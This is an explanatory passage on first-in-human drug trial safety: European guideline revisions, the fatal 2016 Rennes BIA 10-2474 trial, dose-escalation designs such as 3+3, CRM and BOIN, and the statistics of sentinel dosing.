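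Most complaints about the draft guideline concerned its high-risk category. The European Medicines Agency's *Overview of comments received on the draft guideline* (2007) collects responses from more than 50 organisations. The BioIndustry Association, a British trade body, feared that a broad definition of high risk would lead to excessive regulation of new medicines. EuropaBio, its European counterpart, expected delays to first trials. Fresenius Biotech warned that compliance could take much more time and money, and produce data of questionable value.

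The Royal Statistical Society said the draft guideline was much stronger on general recommendations than on practical advice. A European network of clinical research centres objected that most of the recommendations would not have prevented past disasters, and asked the agency to rank the recommendations. The objection seems too harsh for TGN1412, where a lower starting dose, or dosing one volunteer a day before the rest, would have prevented most of the harm. But the network was right that sponsors can't tell from a long, unranked list which precautions matter most.

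EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, argued at a workshop that June that no natural line separated high risk from low. It proposed a title about managing risk in first-in-human trials generally. The agency largely agreed. In the final 2007 text, it dropped the definition of high risk and told sponsors to identify and reduce risk factors, according to PharmaTimes' *Final FIH trial guideline drops controversial high-risk definition*. Removing the label the companies disliked meant that every first-in-human trial came under scrutiny. A German regulator explained in Applied Clinical Trials that sponsors had to discuss the drug's action, its target and the relevance of the animal tests in all first-in-human applications.

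Companies objected again when the agency consulted on the revision. EFPIA's *Submission of comments on 'Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks'* (2017), which contains 253 pages of comments from 22 companies, opposed "one size fits all" rules. BIO (2017), the American biotechnology association, wanted more flexibility for patients with advanced cancer and did not want interim reports to count automatically as substantial amendments. In the final text, the agency allows cancer trials to exceed the highest dose tested in animals if the sponsor can justify it. A trial can also move from one part to the next without an amendment, as long as it stays within criteria set in advance.

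Some requests changed the wording. ACRO (2017), which represents contract research companies, asked the agency to replace the "predefined maximum dose" in the 2016 draft revision with a maximum expected exposure, and the final text uses ACRO's term. Eddleston (2017), writing for two British professional bodies, asked for more detail on the decision-making group, including an independent member. The agency asked sponsors to document the group's membership and remit but left the independent member optional.

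### How firm the rules are

The guideline is not law. When releasing the first draft, the agency explained in *'First-in-man' clinical trials guideline released for public consultation* (2007) that sponsors may depart from the agency's guidelines if they can substantiate their approach. Some provisions still leave sponsors little discretion: the two minimum stopping criteria, the safety review before each new cohort, the written conclusions, and the ban on repeating a dose that has met a stopping rule. The length of the interval, the size of the dose steps and the maximum exposure depend on the sponsor's reasoning.

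This freedom is limited, because a regulator reviews the sponsor's reasoning before the trial starts. Once the regulator has approved the protocol, the sponsor must keep to the numbers it chose unless it gets permission to loosen them. A sponsor that chose a 48-hour interval cannot cut it to 12 hours without permission because the trial is running late.

The guideline's weakness is that regulators judge the same reasoning differently. At the 2018 meeting described by Breithaupt-Grögler and colleagues, the German agency said it regularly objected to trials without a sentinel. The British representative said that the United Kingdom did not require sentinels and that a sponsor could omit one with a suitable justification. In an anonymous poll at the meeting, 88% of 60 respondents said that regulators did not apply the guideline in the same way across Europe. In another poll, 89% of 66 said that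 applicants looked for the country with the lowest hurdles, mostly to save time. These are the impressions of people who chose to attend, many of them from contract research companies, but such people are well placed to know how applicants and regulators behave.

The revision may also have changed trials less than the table suggests. Of the 125 people in early drug development who answered a survey before the meeting, 74% reported at most minor changes in how they chose starting doses, and 68% reported little or no change to their stopping rules. Much of the guideline had probably become normal practice by then. Still, over 90% of respondents thought the new instructions as a whole were a substantial change, and sentinel dosing and maximum exposure were among the subjects that interested them most.

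Amendments are still a burden. Schultz-Heienbrok, Baumann and colleagues (2026), from German regulators, clinics and drug companies, published a consensus paper on designing combined trials that need fewer amendments. A sponsor can avoid many of them by anticipating more outcomes in the original protocol and deciding how to respond to those outcomes before any volunteer has had the drug.

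## The Rennes trial of 2016

European regulators revised their guideline after a trial in Rennes, in western France, that included some of the precautions missing from the TGN1412 trial. The researchers started at a very low dose, treated two volunteers a day before the rest of the first cohort, and left at least a week between cohorts. Between July and December 2015, they gave the drug to 84 people without recording a serious reaction. In the next cohort, one man died and four other volunteers fell ill.

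### The drug and the design

The Portuguese company Bial developed the drug, BIA 10-2474, mainly to treat nerve pain. It blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance in the body that acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. Other companies had tested similar drugs in people. Several had abandoned theirs because they didn't work well enough, but none had seen brain damage. Bial hired Biotrial, a contract research company in Rennes, to run the trial.

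Two official inquiries followed. France's drug regulator, ANSM, convened a committee of scientists and doctors to look for the cause, and the committee published its conclusions in *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (ANSM, 2016). The health minister sent two inspectors from the government's social affairs inspectorate, and their report, *Enquete sur des incidents graves* (d'Autume and Duhamel, 2016), describes how the companies planned the trial and what staff did hour by hour.

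| Part of the trial | Doses in milligrams | People given the drug | Sentinels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single doses | 0.25, 1.25, 2.5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 100 | 48 | In the 0.25 cohort only |
| Two doses, with and without food | 40 | 12 | None |
| Daily doses for 10 days | 2.5, 5, 10, 20 | 24 | None |
| Daily doses, halted after the sixth day | 50 | 6 | None |

Apart from the food study, each cohort had eight volunteers, six on the drug and two on placebo. In the first cohort, Biotrial dosed one person on the drug and one on placebo 24 hours before the others. In later cohorts, it dosed the volunteers one after another, ten minutes apart, according to Bird, Bailey and colleagues in *Statistical issues in first-in-human studies on BIA 10-2474*. The four statisticians who wrote it had all served on the Royal Statistical Society's working party on TGN1412.

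Bial had one approval for both single and repeated doses, and the approved protocol named no dose for any of the repeated-dose cohorts. Bial and Biotrial were to choose those doses together as results came in. The ethics committee asked to check the volunteers' information documents once the companies had chosen the later doses. Biotrial declined, saying the study's schedule was very tight.

### From the first symptoms to the halt

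The 50-milligram cohort started on Wednesday 6 January 2016 and took its fifth dose on Sunday the 10th. In d'Autume and Duhamel's reconstruction of that day, one man reported a minor symptom at about 9 a.m. Two hours later he had a different one, which in hindsight suggested a neurological problem, but it passed within an hour. A doctor saw him walking about in the afternoon, apparently not confused. The man then took a nap. At about 6:30 p.m., the other volunteers told staff that something was wrong with him.

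The duty doctor found alarming signs, and Biotrial asked for an ambulance at 8:23 p.m. The transfer letter mentioned a possible link with the drug. A hospital doctor raised the idea of sending the man back if his brain scan was normal, but the duty doctor refused because Biotrial could not monitor him properly.

Hospital staff worried about his condition all night. At 5:12 a.m. he scored 14 on the Glasgow scale, on which 15 means fully alert, and at 7:30 the hospital called the neurologist back. At 8:00, without first phoning the hospital, Biotrial began giving the other seven volunteers their sixth dose. Five received the drug and two the placebo. A Biotrial doctor called the hospital at about 9:00, and by 9:56 the man's score had fallen to 8, the usual threshold for coma. Biotrial staff later told the inspectors that they had expected him to come back and that nobody had asked themselves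 whether to continue.

Bial and Biotrial suspended dosing that afternoon. The man died on 17 January. Four of the five people who had taken a sixth dose also fell ill, and the fifth went into hospital as a precaution. Bird and colleagues date these admissions to 11–13 January, but d'Autume and Duhamel date them to 13–15 January. ANSM's committee gives both sets of dates.

All five who fell ill had headaches. Three had reduced consciousness, two had memory problems, and three had symptoms of damage to the cerebellum, which coordinates movement. Scans of four showed abnormalities in part of the brainstem and, on both sides of the brain, in the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Two of the survivors still had problems with coordination and memory when they left hospital, and the other two left without apparent lasting effects.

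### Why the harm appeared on the fifth day

Six people had taken a single dose of 100 milligrams without apparent harm. Another six had taken 20 milligrams a day for ten days, or 200 milligrams in total. The man who died had taken 250 milligrams over five days. ANSM's committee concluded that the drug had probably built up in the volunteers' brains until it reached a harmful level.

On paper, the dose had looked reasonable. In the 10-milligram cohort, daily dosing had raised exposure to about 1.7 times that of a single dose. If the same factor held at 50 milligrams, the volunteers would have had less exposure than those who took 100 at once:

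50 × 1.7 = 85 milligrams

From about 20 milligrams a day, however, exposure to the drug rose faster than the dose, most likely because the body was reaching the limit of how fast it could remove the drug. In some members of the last cohort, the level in the blood was still rising slowly at the fifth and sixth doses.

A simplified calculation shows how much the rate of clearance matters. The committee estimated a half-life of about 10 hours from the people who had taken a single 100-milligram dose. At that rate, 19% of a dose is left after a day, and the amount in the body levels off at about 62 milligrams. If the half-life lengthens to 24 hours, half of each dose is left the next day, and the amount just after the fifth dose is:

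50 + 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + 3.125 ≈ 97 milligrams

That is almost the largest single dose, and the volunteer is exposed to it for much longer. Bird and colleagues similarly argue that 50 milligrams a day would be hard to justify unless the half-life was known to be a day at most.

The last cohort was also getting ten times the dose needed to block FAAH almost completely, which was about 5 milligrams. The committee thought the surplus had probably bound to other structures in the brain.

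### An observation interval too short for slow harm

Biotrial's 24-hour interval in the first cohort was long enough to catch a reaction such as a cytokine storm. The same interval would have been much less useful in the 50-milligram cohort. If one volunteer there had started a day before the others and gone into hospital on the evening of his fifth dose, the others would already have had four doses. They might have escaped injury if Biotrial had stopped dosing at once, but nobody knows whether four doses were safe.

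A sentinel who completed all ten days before anyone else started would very probably have protected the other five. Using a sentinel this way in all five repeated-dose cohorts would have added about 50 days to a trial that had been running for six months, a substantial delay and much longer than the extra week per cohort that would have been enough in London. ANSM's committee recommended staggering repeated doses as well as single ones, but did not say by how long. Bird and colleagues suggested that some cohorts might need several pairs of sentinels, at intervals of 24 hours or longer. Some trial designs also allow for harm appearing late, but Biotrial did not use them.

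The 84 people treated earlier provided less evidence of safety than it might seem, because none of them had taken so much of the drug for so long, and 60 had taken only one or two doses.

Biotrial also wasn't looking very closely for subtle effects on the brain. The committee was astonished that the companies had planned no cognitive tests during follow-up for a drug that acts on the nervous system. Two volunteers in the 10-milligram repeated-dose cohort each had blurred vision twice, for 10 to 30 minutes at a time. The companies' safety committee judged that the drug was not responsible, and nobody reported the same problem at 20 milligrams.

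Bird and colleagues cite a Le Figaro report that a later scan showed one of these two volunteers had had a stroke, possibly around the time of the trial. By April 2016, ANSM's committee had found no abnormality in the earlier volunteers that it thought the drug was likely to have caused. A separate review for ANSM covered 84 people who had taken the drug, 77 of whom had complete medical and scan records. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, Bial maintained that there had been "no alerts or signals" in the earlier cohorts.

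### Dose steps that grew late in the trial

In the repeated-dose part, the companies doubled the daily dose three times, from 2.5 to 20 milligrams, and then raised it to 50. The first increase added 2.5 milligrams and the last added 30. Both inquiry panels thought the steps should have become smaller as the dose rose. Doubling adds little at low doses, but it can take a whole cohort past a dangerous threshold when the dose is already close to one.

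The companies also made the last dose increase with blood measurements from the 10-milligram cohort but not from the 20-milligram one, which had finished 19 days earlier. The missing measurements might have shown that the drug was starting to accumulate faster than expected. ANSM's committee thought the size of this increase had probably contributed significantly to the accident. Bial's experts replied that doses below 100 milligrams had an adequate safety margin, because people had tolerated single doses of 100 milligrams well, and that the variation between volunteers was normal. D'Autume and Duhamel said they could not settle this disagreement.

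The case against going to 50 milligrams at all seems stronger. The committee calculated from animal tests that 10 to 40 milligrams should block FAAH completely in people. When 5 milligrams turned out to be enough, the planned maximum of 100 milligrams became 20 times the effective dose, but the companies did not revise it. It emerged at a conference in December 2016 that they had not consulted pharmacodynamic (PD) data, which measure a drug's effects, before raising the dose. "Without the PD data, they were flying blind," said David Webb, the president of the British Pharmacological Society.

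A cohort at 30 milligrams might still have fallen ill, perhaps later in the ten days. Smaller steps make it more likely that the first harm is mild, but they can't guarantee it when the effect sets in as suddenly as it did here.

### A halt that came after the next dose

The protocol's stopping rules were weak. The companies had to stop raising the dose if four people in a cohort had severe reactions of the same kind that were related to the drug. For abnormal laboratory results, vital signs or heart tracings, the threshold was six people, which was everyone in the cohort taking the drug. The protocol had no rule for a serious event such as a hospital admission, or for when to stop dosing the rest of a cohort. Under the minimum criteria that European regulators adopted in 2017, one serious reaction with a possible link to the drug would have been enough to require a stop.

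More than eleven hours passed between the request for an ambulance and the next morning's dose, so there was time to phone the hospital or postpone the dose. But the inspectors found that none of Biotrial's many written procedures covered this situation, so the decision fell to the staff on duty, who followed the schedule. A rule could have suspended everyone's next dose after a hospital admission until a named doctor had reviewed the case. Following it would have required no diagnosis or unusual alertness.

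It is less certain that such a rule would have prevented the other injuries. The five other volunteers on the drug had each taken 250 milligrams before the sixth dose, which added 50 more. Bird and colleagues cite evidence that one of them had symptoms on the fifth day, before the disputed dose. Stopping before the sixth dose could have made the injuries milder or spared some of the volunteers, but they had already taken too much of the drug for this to be relied on.

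### The inquiries and the companies' replies

d'Autume and Duhamel concluded that the regulator had authorised the trial lawfully and that the protocol broke no rules, but that it did not protect the volunteers well enough. They found three major failings in how the companies handled the emergency. Biotrial gave the sixth dose without asking about the man in hospital. It did not tell the other volunteers about his condition or ask whether they still consented. And the companies did not inform the regulator until 14 January, three days after suspending the trial, although the inspectors accepted that the reporting rules were unclear.

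Biotrial contested these findings. It argued that no law required it to seek news from the hospital, that the hospital's doctors had a duty to keep it informed, and that the man's serious deterioration became apparent only after 9:00. The inspectors answered that a company responsible for volunteers has to seek such information, especially when its own doctor has raised a possible link with the drug. The inspectors seem right, because Biotrial's argument about what it knew at 8:00 is weak when it had not asked the hospital.

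After the inspectors' preliminary findings, the company also said the supposed failings were "in no way the cause" of the harm, as quoted in AFP's *'Major shortcomings' in French drug trial death lab* (2016). That is true of the man who died, because he fell ill before any of the failings occurred, but nobody has established it for the other volunteers who were harmed.

The inspectors also looked at the ethics committee that had reviewed the protocol. Biotrial had submitted 55 of the 72 drug studies the committee examined between 2013 and 2015. The inspectors found nothing illegal in this, but worried that such familiarity could make the committee less vigilant.

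The French health ministry adopted all 19 of the inspectors' recommendations and demanded that Biotrial produce a plan to prevent a repeat. Biotrial replied that it had already begun one, according to CenterWatch's *Biotrial contests Marisol Touraine's statement, disagrees with IGAS*.

### What remains disputed about the mechanism

ANSM's committee considered it very unlikely that the harm came from blocking FAAH or from the extra anandamide, since other drugs had safely blocked FAAH and raised anandamide. It favoured two explanations. FAAH belongs to a family of about 300 related enzymes, and the surplus drug may have blocked others in the brain. Bial had tested the drug against only a handful of other enzymes. Alternatively, a fragment that breaks off the molecule when it binds may have damaged brain cells or blood vessels.

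Later work supports the view that BIA 10-2474 was unusual. *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2021), a review, reports that American and European regulators both concluded that the drug had harmed people by acting on something other than its target, and that hundreds of people have taken other FAAH blockers without similar harm. *Alcohol-Endocannabinoid Interactions* (2022) reports that researchers found several unintended targets unique to BIA 10-2474, and that its action on them probably disrupted cells' metabolism and killed the cells.

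It is still unclear why the animal tests gave so little warning. The committee examined tests in four species and found nothing that should have kept the drug from human trials. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, a 2026 review, gives more weight to the warning signs, reporting that animals became weak and uncoordinated even at doses below the toxic range. No one has explained why one of the six volunteers took all six doses and had no symptoms.

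## How dose-escalation designs decide the next step

In Rennes, the protocol let Bial and Biotrial keep raising the dose unless four of the six people on the drug had the same kind of severe reaction. If a dose caused such a reaction in half of all people, a cohort of six would have three or fewer reactions about 66% of the time, and the companies could have raised the dose again. Statisticians judge rules for raising doses by assuming a true level of risk and calculating how often a rule would lead a team to raise the dose, keep it the same or stop.

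Dose-escalation rules determine the next cohort's dose, unlike sentinel dosing, which protects people within a cohort. Most of these rules come from cancer trials, where doctors accept more harm than they would in healthy volunteers. The usual aim is to find the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose at which the share of patients with a dose-limiting toxicity stays close to a chosen target, often 20% to 30%. Doctors traditionally count toxicities during the first cycle of treatment.

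### The 3+3 design

The most common rule is the 3+3 design. The team treats three patients at a dose and then acts on the number of toxicities:

- If none of the three has one, the next three patients get the next higher dose.
- If one has one, three more patients get the same dose. The team goes up only if none of these three has a toxicity.
- If two or more patients at a dose have one, the team stops going up and takes the dose below as the maximum tolerated dose. Many teams first treat up to six patients at that lower dose to check it.

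If each patient at a dose has a probability *p* of a toxicity, the chance of going up is:

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

The first term is the chance that none of three patients has a toxicity. The second is the chance that exactly one does and none of the next three do. When *p* is 0.1, the sum is 0.729 + 0.177, or about 91%.

| True toxicity rate | Chance of going up |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
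| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |

About one team in six would go on to a higher dose after testing one that harms half of patients. That is a serious error rate, though much lower than the 66% under the Rennes rule. The design can also lead teams to stop too early. They stop 9% of the time at a dose that harms only one patient in ten, so a trial that has to pass four such doses gets past all of them only about 67% of the time.

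At a true toxicity rate of 30%, the 3+3 design is about as likely to escalate the dose as not. Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics*, estimate that the design effectively targets a rate of about 20%. A team that would accept 30%, or only 10%, can't adjust the rule to target that rate instead.

The team decides after treating at most six patients at a dose, which leaves the true toxicity rate very uncertain. If one of six patients has a toxicity, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.4% to 64% (Yuan, Hess and colleagues, 2016, *Bayesian Optimal Interval Design*). The rule also ignores what happened at other doses.

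### The continual reassessment method

In the continual reassessment method, or CRM, the team uses the results from every dose to choose the next one. Before the trial, the team guesses the toxicity rate at each dose and chooses a formula for a curve relating dose to toxicity. After each patient or cohort, a computer updates the curve. The next patient or cohort gets the dose whose estimated toxicity rate is closest to the target, although teams usually don't skip untested doses.

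In the version that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues used, the computer raises all the initial guesses to the same power and adjusts that power as results come in, so a toxicity at any one dose changes the estimates for every dose. Suppose the guesses for four doses are 5%, 10%, 20% and 35%, and the target is 20%. At first, the third dose matches the target. If patients then have more toxicities than expected, a lower power will fit the results better. With a power of 0.7, the four estimates become about 12%, 20%, 32% and 48%, so the next patient gets the second dose.

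The trial team doesn't have to use the dose that the statistical model suggests. *Embracing model-based designs for dose-finding trials* (Love, Brown and colleagues, 2017) describes that dose as a guideline for the team's decision.

Escalation with overdose control (EWOC), a related but more cautious design, gives the next patient the highest dose with an estimated probability of no more than, say, 25% of exceeding the maximum tolerated dose.

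### The Bayesian optimal interval design

Yuan and colleagues wanted a rule as easy to follow as the 3+3 design but closer to the CRM in accuracy. In their Bayesian optimal interval (BOIN) design, the trial team calculates the share of patients treated at the current dose who had a toxicity. For a 30% target, the team raises the dose if that share is 23.6% or less, lowers it if the share is 35.8% or more, and otherwise keeps it the same.

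These boundaries come from comparing three possible true rates: the 30% target, a rate of 18% that would be low enough to justify going up, and a rate of 42% that would be high enough to require going down. By default, the outer two are 0.6 and 1.4 times the target. If all three are equally likely beforehand, the boundaries minimise the chance of a wrong decision. The lower boundary is the observed rate that fits 18% and 30% equally well:

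ln(0.82 ÷ 0.70) ÷ ln[(0.30 × 0.82) ÷ (0.18 × 0.70)] ≈ 0.236

Suppose two of six patients have had a toxicity. The observed rate is 33%, between the boundaries, so the team treats more patients at the same dose. Under the 3+3 design, it would have stopped. With one toxicity in six, or 17%, the team would raise the dose under either design.

The boundaries change with the target. For a 10% target, they are 7.8% and 11.9%. The team then lowers the dose if one of the first eight patients has a toxicity, and it can raise the dose after one toxicity only if it has treated at least 13 patients at the current dose. A team that tolerates little harm therefore either reacts to a single case or needs a fairly large group.

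Yuan and colleagues illustrate the design with an invented trial of 30 patients. Two of the first three patients at the fourth dose have toxicities, so the team returns to the third dose. Three more patients have no toxicities there, bringing the total to one toxicity in eight patients. The team then returns to the fourth dose and stays there. By the end, five of 17 patients at that dose have had toxicities, or 29%, almost exactly the target. A team using the 3+3 design would have chosen the third dose after the two early toxicities.

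Returning to a dose that has just harmed two of three people may be reasonable in advanced cancer, where too low a dose can deprive a patient of the benefit of treatment. The European guideline would not allow it in healthy volunteers.

Once at least three patients have had a dose, a team using BOIN abandons it and all higher doses if there is more than a 95% probability that its toxicity rate exceeds the target. If every rate was equally plausible beforehand and the target is 30%, three toxicities in three patients give a probability of about 99%, so the team abandons the dose. Two in three give about 92%, so the fourth dose stayed available in the invented trial.

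### Designs for harm that appears late

All these rules depend on knowing whether each patient has had a toxicity. When harm can take months to appear, the team must either wait months after every cohort or decide with incomplete information. *Practicalities in running early-phase trials using the time-to-event continual reassessment method (TiTE-CRM)* explains that the ordinary CRM requires every patient to complete the observation period before the next dose decision, which may be impractical in radiotherapy trials.

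In the time-to-event version, TITE-CRM, a patient who has had no toxicity so far counts partially, with a weight that grows over time, while a patient who has had a toxicity counts fully at once. *Implementing the time-to-event continual reassessment method in the presence of partial orders* describes the weights for a trial combining a drug with radiotherapy in head and neck cancer. A patient without toxicity counts for 60% after eight weeks, 80% after 12 and 100% after a year. The weight rises linearly between these points, so it is 90% at 32 weeks.

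If the toxicity rate at a dose is *p* and a patient's weight is *w*, the model sets the probability of seeing no toxicity so far at 1 − *w* × *p*. With a true rate of 30%, three fully observed patients would all be free of toxicity about 34% of the time. With weights of 60%, the probability rises to 0.82³, or about 55%. The absence of toxicity at eight weeks is therefore weaker evidence of safety than its absence after full observation, and the model lowers its estimate of the toxicity rate by less.

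The weights are accurate only if the team is right about when harm will appear. *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* reviewed 61 published TITE-CRM trials and found that 54% had assumed a toxicity was equally likely at any time in the observation period. This assumption was hard to check because toxicities were sparse and 57% of the trials did not report when they had occurred. In Rennes, equal weighting over the ten planned days would have given each volunteer in the last cohort a weight of 40% after four days without symptoms. If the drug was building up, those early days should have counted for much less.

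Interval designs also have a time-to-event version. *Dose finding studies for therapies with late‐onset toxicities* describes TITE-BOIN, in which the team uses the same boundaries but also accounts for the total time it has observed patients. The team can still prepare the decision table before the trial.

In simulations, using partial information can save a lot of time with little loss of accuracy. *BE-BOIN* compared two interval designs that also place extra patients at lower doses already under study. The version that waited for full observation found the right dose in 56.1% of simulated trials on average, compared with 55.4% for the version that used partial observation. In the first two scenarios, using partial observation shortened the trial by about a quarter and hardly changed the number of patients overdosed. A third version, based on the CRM, overdosed 3.9 more patients on average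 than the interval design that used partial observation.

None of this protects patients who join while earlier patients are still at risk. To shorten the trial, the team accepts that more people may have had a dangerous dose by the time the first harm appears.

### How often the designs find the right dose

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simulated trials in which the third dose was correct, with a toxicity rate of 20%. The rate at the fourth dose was 71% in one set of trials, 42% in another and 34% in the third. The smaller increases made the correct dose harder to identify. The table gives results for the three sets in that order. It includes accelerated titration, in which the team treats one patient per dose until the first toxicity and then switches to the 3+3 design.

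| Design | Trials that chose the right dose | Patients given more than the right dose |
|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | 68%, 49%, 37% | 18%, 23%, 24% |
| Accelerated titration | 63%, 36%, 27% | 43%, 47%, 49% |
| CRM | 76%, 74%, 54% | 9%, 15%, 16% |
| BOIN | 72%, 59%, 40% | 9%, 13%, 13% |
| EWOC | 70%, 57%, 40% | 12%, 30%, 36% |

The continual reassessment method (CRM) found the right dose most often in all three cases, but it was still wrong almost half the time in the hardest one. Accelerated titration needed a median of only six to eight patients, but nearly half of its patients received too high a dose.

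Comparing percentages somewhat favors the newer designs, because the 3+3 trials used 13 to 15 patients on average and the CRM, BOIN and EWOC trials used up to 21 or 24. The designs therefore differ less in the number of patients overdosed than in the percentage. In the hardest case, the number is roughly 3.5 patients per trial with the 3+3 design, 3.4 with the CRM, 2.8 with BOIN and 7.5 with EWOC.

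A larger set of simulations tested each design with 36 patients. Gao, Fernandes and Klein assessed these simulations for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *Statistical Review and Evaluation*. Across 1,000 randomly generated dose-toxicity curves, BOIN and the CRM beat the 3+3 design by about 15–20% at choosing the right dose. BOIN did no better on the share of patients treated at doses with a toxicity rate of 33% or more, but it did reduce the risk of a trial in which over half the patients received too high a dose. Ying Yuan, who helped run the simulations, had also helped invent BOIN, which makes the unfavourable safety result more convincing.

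EWOC was among the safest designs in that study, although it had overdosed many patients in the simulations by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues. Gao and colleagues note that results depend on how a team sets each design's parameters, so a design's name is a poor guide to its safety. Stricter limits on overdosing also have drawbacks. *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials* found that one model-based design with such a limit often stopped raising the dose too soon and had a low rate of correct choices.

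### Why the 3+3 design persisted

Statisticians have recommended alternatives to the 3+3 design since the 1990s, but adoption has been limited. Of 34 early cancer trials published in the journal *Clinical Cancer Research* in 2015, 32 used the 3+3 design or a close variant, according to Yuan and colleagues. In *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, Li, Zhou and Yan (2024) found that the 3+3 design still accounted for about 74% of trials published from 2020 to 2022, while model-based designs had reached about 10%.

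A doctor can learn the 3+3 rules in a minute and check every decision by hand. The CRM needs a statistician during the trial and results entered promptly, and many doctors regard it as a black box. Love and colleagues sent a survey to 200 researchers, and 79 replied. The barriers to model-based designs they named most often were a lack of training (57%), the lead investigator's preference for the 3+3 design (53%) and too few resources to design a study before it was funded (50%). Some had tried a model-based design and found it slower or larger than they expected.

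Safety is also a reasonable argument for the old rule. *A new pragmatic design for dose escalation in phase 1 clinical trials* notes that rule-based designs are less accurate but likely to cause fewer toxicities. But it also cites a comparison of real trials in which 11 model-based trials were shorter and had a lower percentage of toxicities than 161 rule-based trials. Eleven trials are too few to establish which type of design is safer, particularly as nobody assigned the designs at random and the drugs may have differed.

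### Regulators and the maximum tolerated dose

Regulators are not the main obstacle to newer designs. British regulators endorse designs other than the 3+3, although over 20% of the researchers in Love and colleagues' survey thought that regulators preferred it. In December 2021, the FDA declared BOIN fit for finding the maximum tolerated dose in its *Determination Letter*, without ruling out other designs. FDA reviewers had found technical errors in the published derivation, which the inventors corrected.

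The FDA has since questioned whether cancer researchers should look for the maximum tolerated dose at all. Its *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024) traces that aim to older chemotherapy drugs, which usually worked better at higher doses and were given to patients with few alternatives. Many newer drugs act on a specific target and may work just as well at a lower dose. Patients may also take them for years, so even mild diarrhoea can eventually make them stop. *Recruitment, outcomes, and toxicity trends in phase I oncology trials* cites a study of almost 700 patients, most of them on targeted drugs, in which those given less than a quarter of the maximum tolerated dose did about as well as those given more than three quarters. About half of the dose-escalation studies that Li and colleagues reviewed never reached a maximum tolerated dose.

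The FDA recommends that companies compare several doses before seeking approval, preferably by randomly assigning patients to them. It also recommends that they consider milder and longer-lasting side effects as well as dose-limiting ones. It wants protocols to state what the team will do if toxicities become too frequent, such as pausing the trial or closing one dose group. The guidance is not binding, but the agency can put a trial on hold if the company has not justified its doses.

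### The assumption that risk rises with dose

All these designs assume that a higher dose is at least as risky as a lower one. A team needs this assumption to treat good results at one dose as a reason to try the next, or to consider the dose below a harmful one safer. Gao and colleagues call the BOIN rules intuitively reasonable when the assumption holds, but warn that the rules may fail for drug combinations.

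In a trial that combines drugs A and B, one group may get more of A and less of B than another, so neither group clearly has the higher dose. If the first group does well, the team still doesn't know whether the other combination is safe. A company could face the same difficulty if it gives an AI model more users but fewer permissions in one stage of a rollout than in another.

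## What a small first group can and cannot detect

Basic probability shows how often a small first group is likely to reveal a harm and how many people a staggered start can spare from it. Records from real trials are much less helpful because they rarely link harms to the order in which people received the drug.

### The chance of seeing a harm

Suppose a drug harms each person who takes it with probability *p*, independently of the others. One person escapes harm with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* people all escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one harm is therefore:

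1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| True risk per person | 1 person | 6 people | 36 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 98% | over 99% |
| 10% | 10% | 47% | 98% |
| 1% | 1% | 6% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3.5% |

The first cohort usually has six people on the drug, and the median for a whole trial was 36 among the placebo-controlled or similar studies in healthy volunteers that the Royal Statistical Society examined. The same formula applies to staff trying a new AI model.

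In *Sentinel Dosing*, a statement for the American College of Clinical Pharmacology, Bonate, Rogge and colleagues (2025) use the odds of detecting a harm to argue against requiring sentinels for every drug. One person in a sentinel pair gets a placebo, so a harm that affects half of the people who take the drug has only a 50% chance of appearing. If the harm affects 10%, giving the drug to six people would reveal it only about half the time. They worry that a sentinel who stays well creates a false sense of security, and that some ethics committees ask for sentinels as if they could make up for poor study of the drug beforehand.

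A clean result from a small group is indeed weak evidence. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with six unharmed people, set the chance of that result at 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)⁶ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

A drug that harms 39% of people would still leave everyone in a group of six unharmed one time in 20. For a single sentinel, the harm rate that would be missed equally often is 95%. For 36 people it is 8%, assuming they all had the same dose, which they don't in a dose-escalation trial. Lowering that rate to 1% takes about 300 unharmed people.

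The Royal Statistical Society's working party found that the investigator's brochure for TGN1412 mistakenly treated the absence of a meaningful effect in laboratory and animal experiments as permission to go ahead in several places. The working party wanted researchers to assume that a harm exists until they have evidence against it. A trial in six healthy volunteers can provide that evidence only for very common harms.

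### How much harm a staggered start prevents

Suppose *n* people are due to take the drug, and each has an independent chance *p* of being harmed by it. If they all take it together, the expected number harmed is *np*. Now suppose they take it one at a time, any harm appears before the next person's turn, and the clinic stops at the first harm. At most one person is then harmed, so the expected number equals the chance that anyone is harmed, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

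The European guideline's usual arrangement falls between these. One sentinel takes the drug, and if nothing happens the others take it together. The expected number harmed is:

*p* + (1 − *p*)(*n* − 1)*p*

For six people, the three arrangements compare as follows.

| True risk per person | All at once (no waits) | One sentinel, then five together (one wait) | One at a time (five waits) |
|---|---|---|---|
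| 100% | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.75 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.0595 | 0.059 |

Dosing a single sentinel first prevents (*n* − 1)*p*² harms on average compared with dosing all *n* people at once, where *p* is each person's risk of harm. Because the risk is squared, a tenfold drop in risk reduces the benefit a hundredfold. In a cohort of six, a sentinel spares five people if the drug harms everyone, but at a 1% risk it would take about 2,000 cohorts to spare one person.

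When the risk of harm is intermediate, using only one sentinel gives up much of the possible benefit of staggered dosing. If a drug harms half the people who take it, dosing a second person after another wait raises the chance of catching the harm from one half to three quarters. Bird and colleagues proposed extra pairs for cases where volunteers may differ widely in susceptibility.

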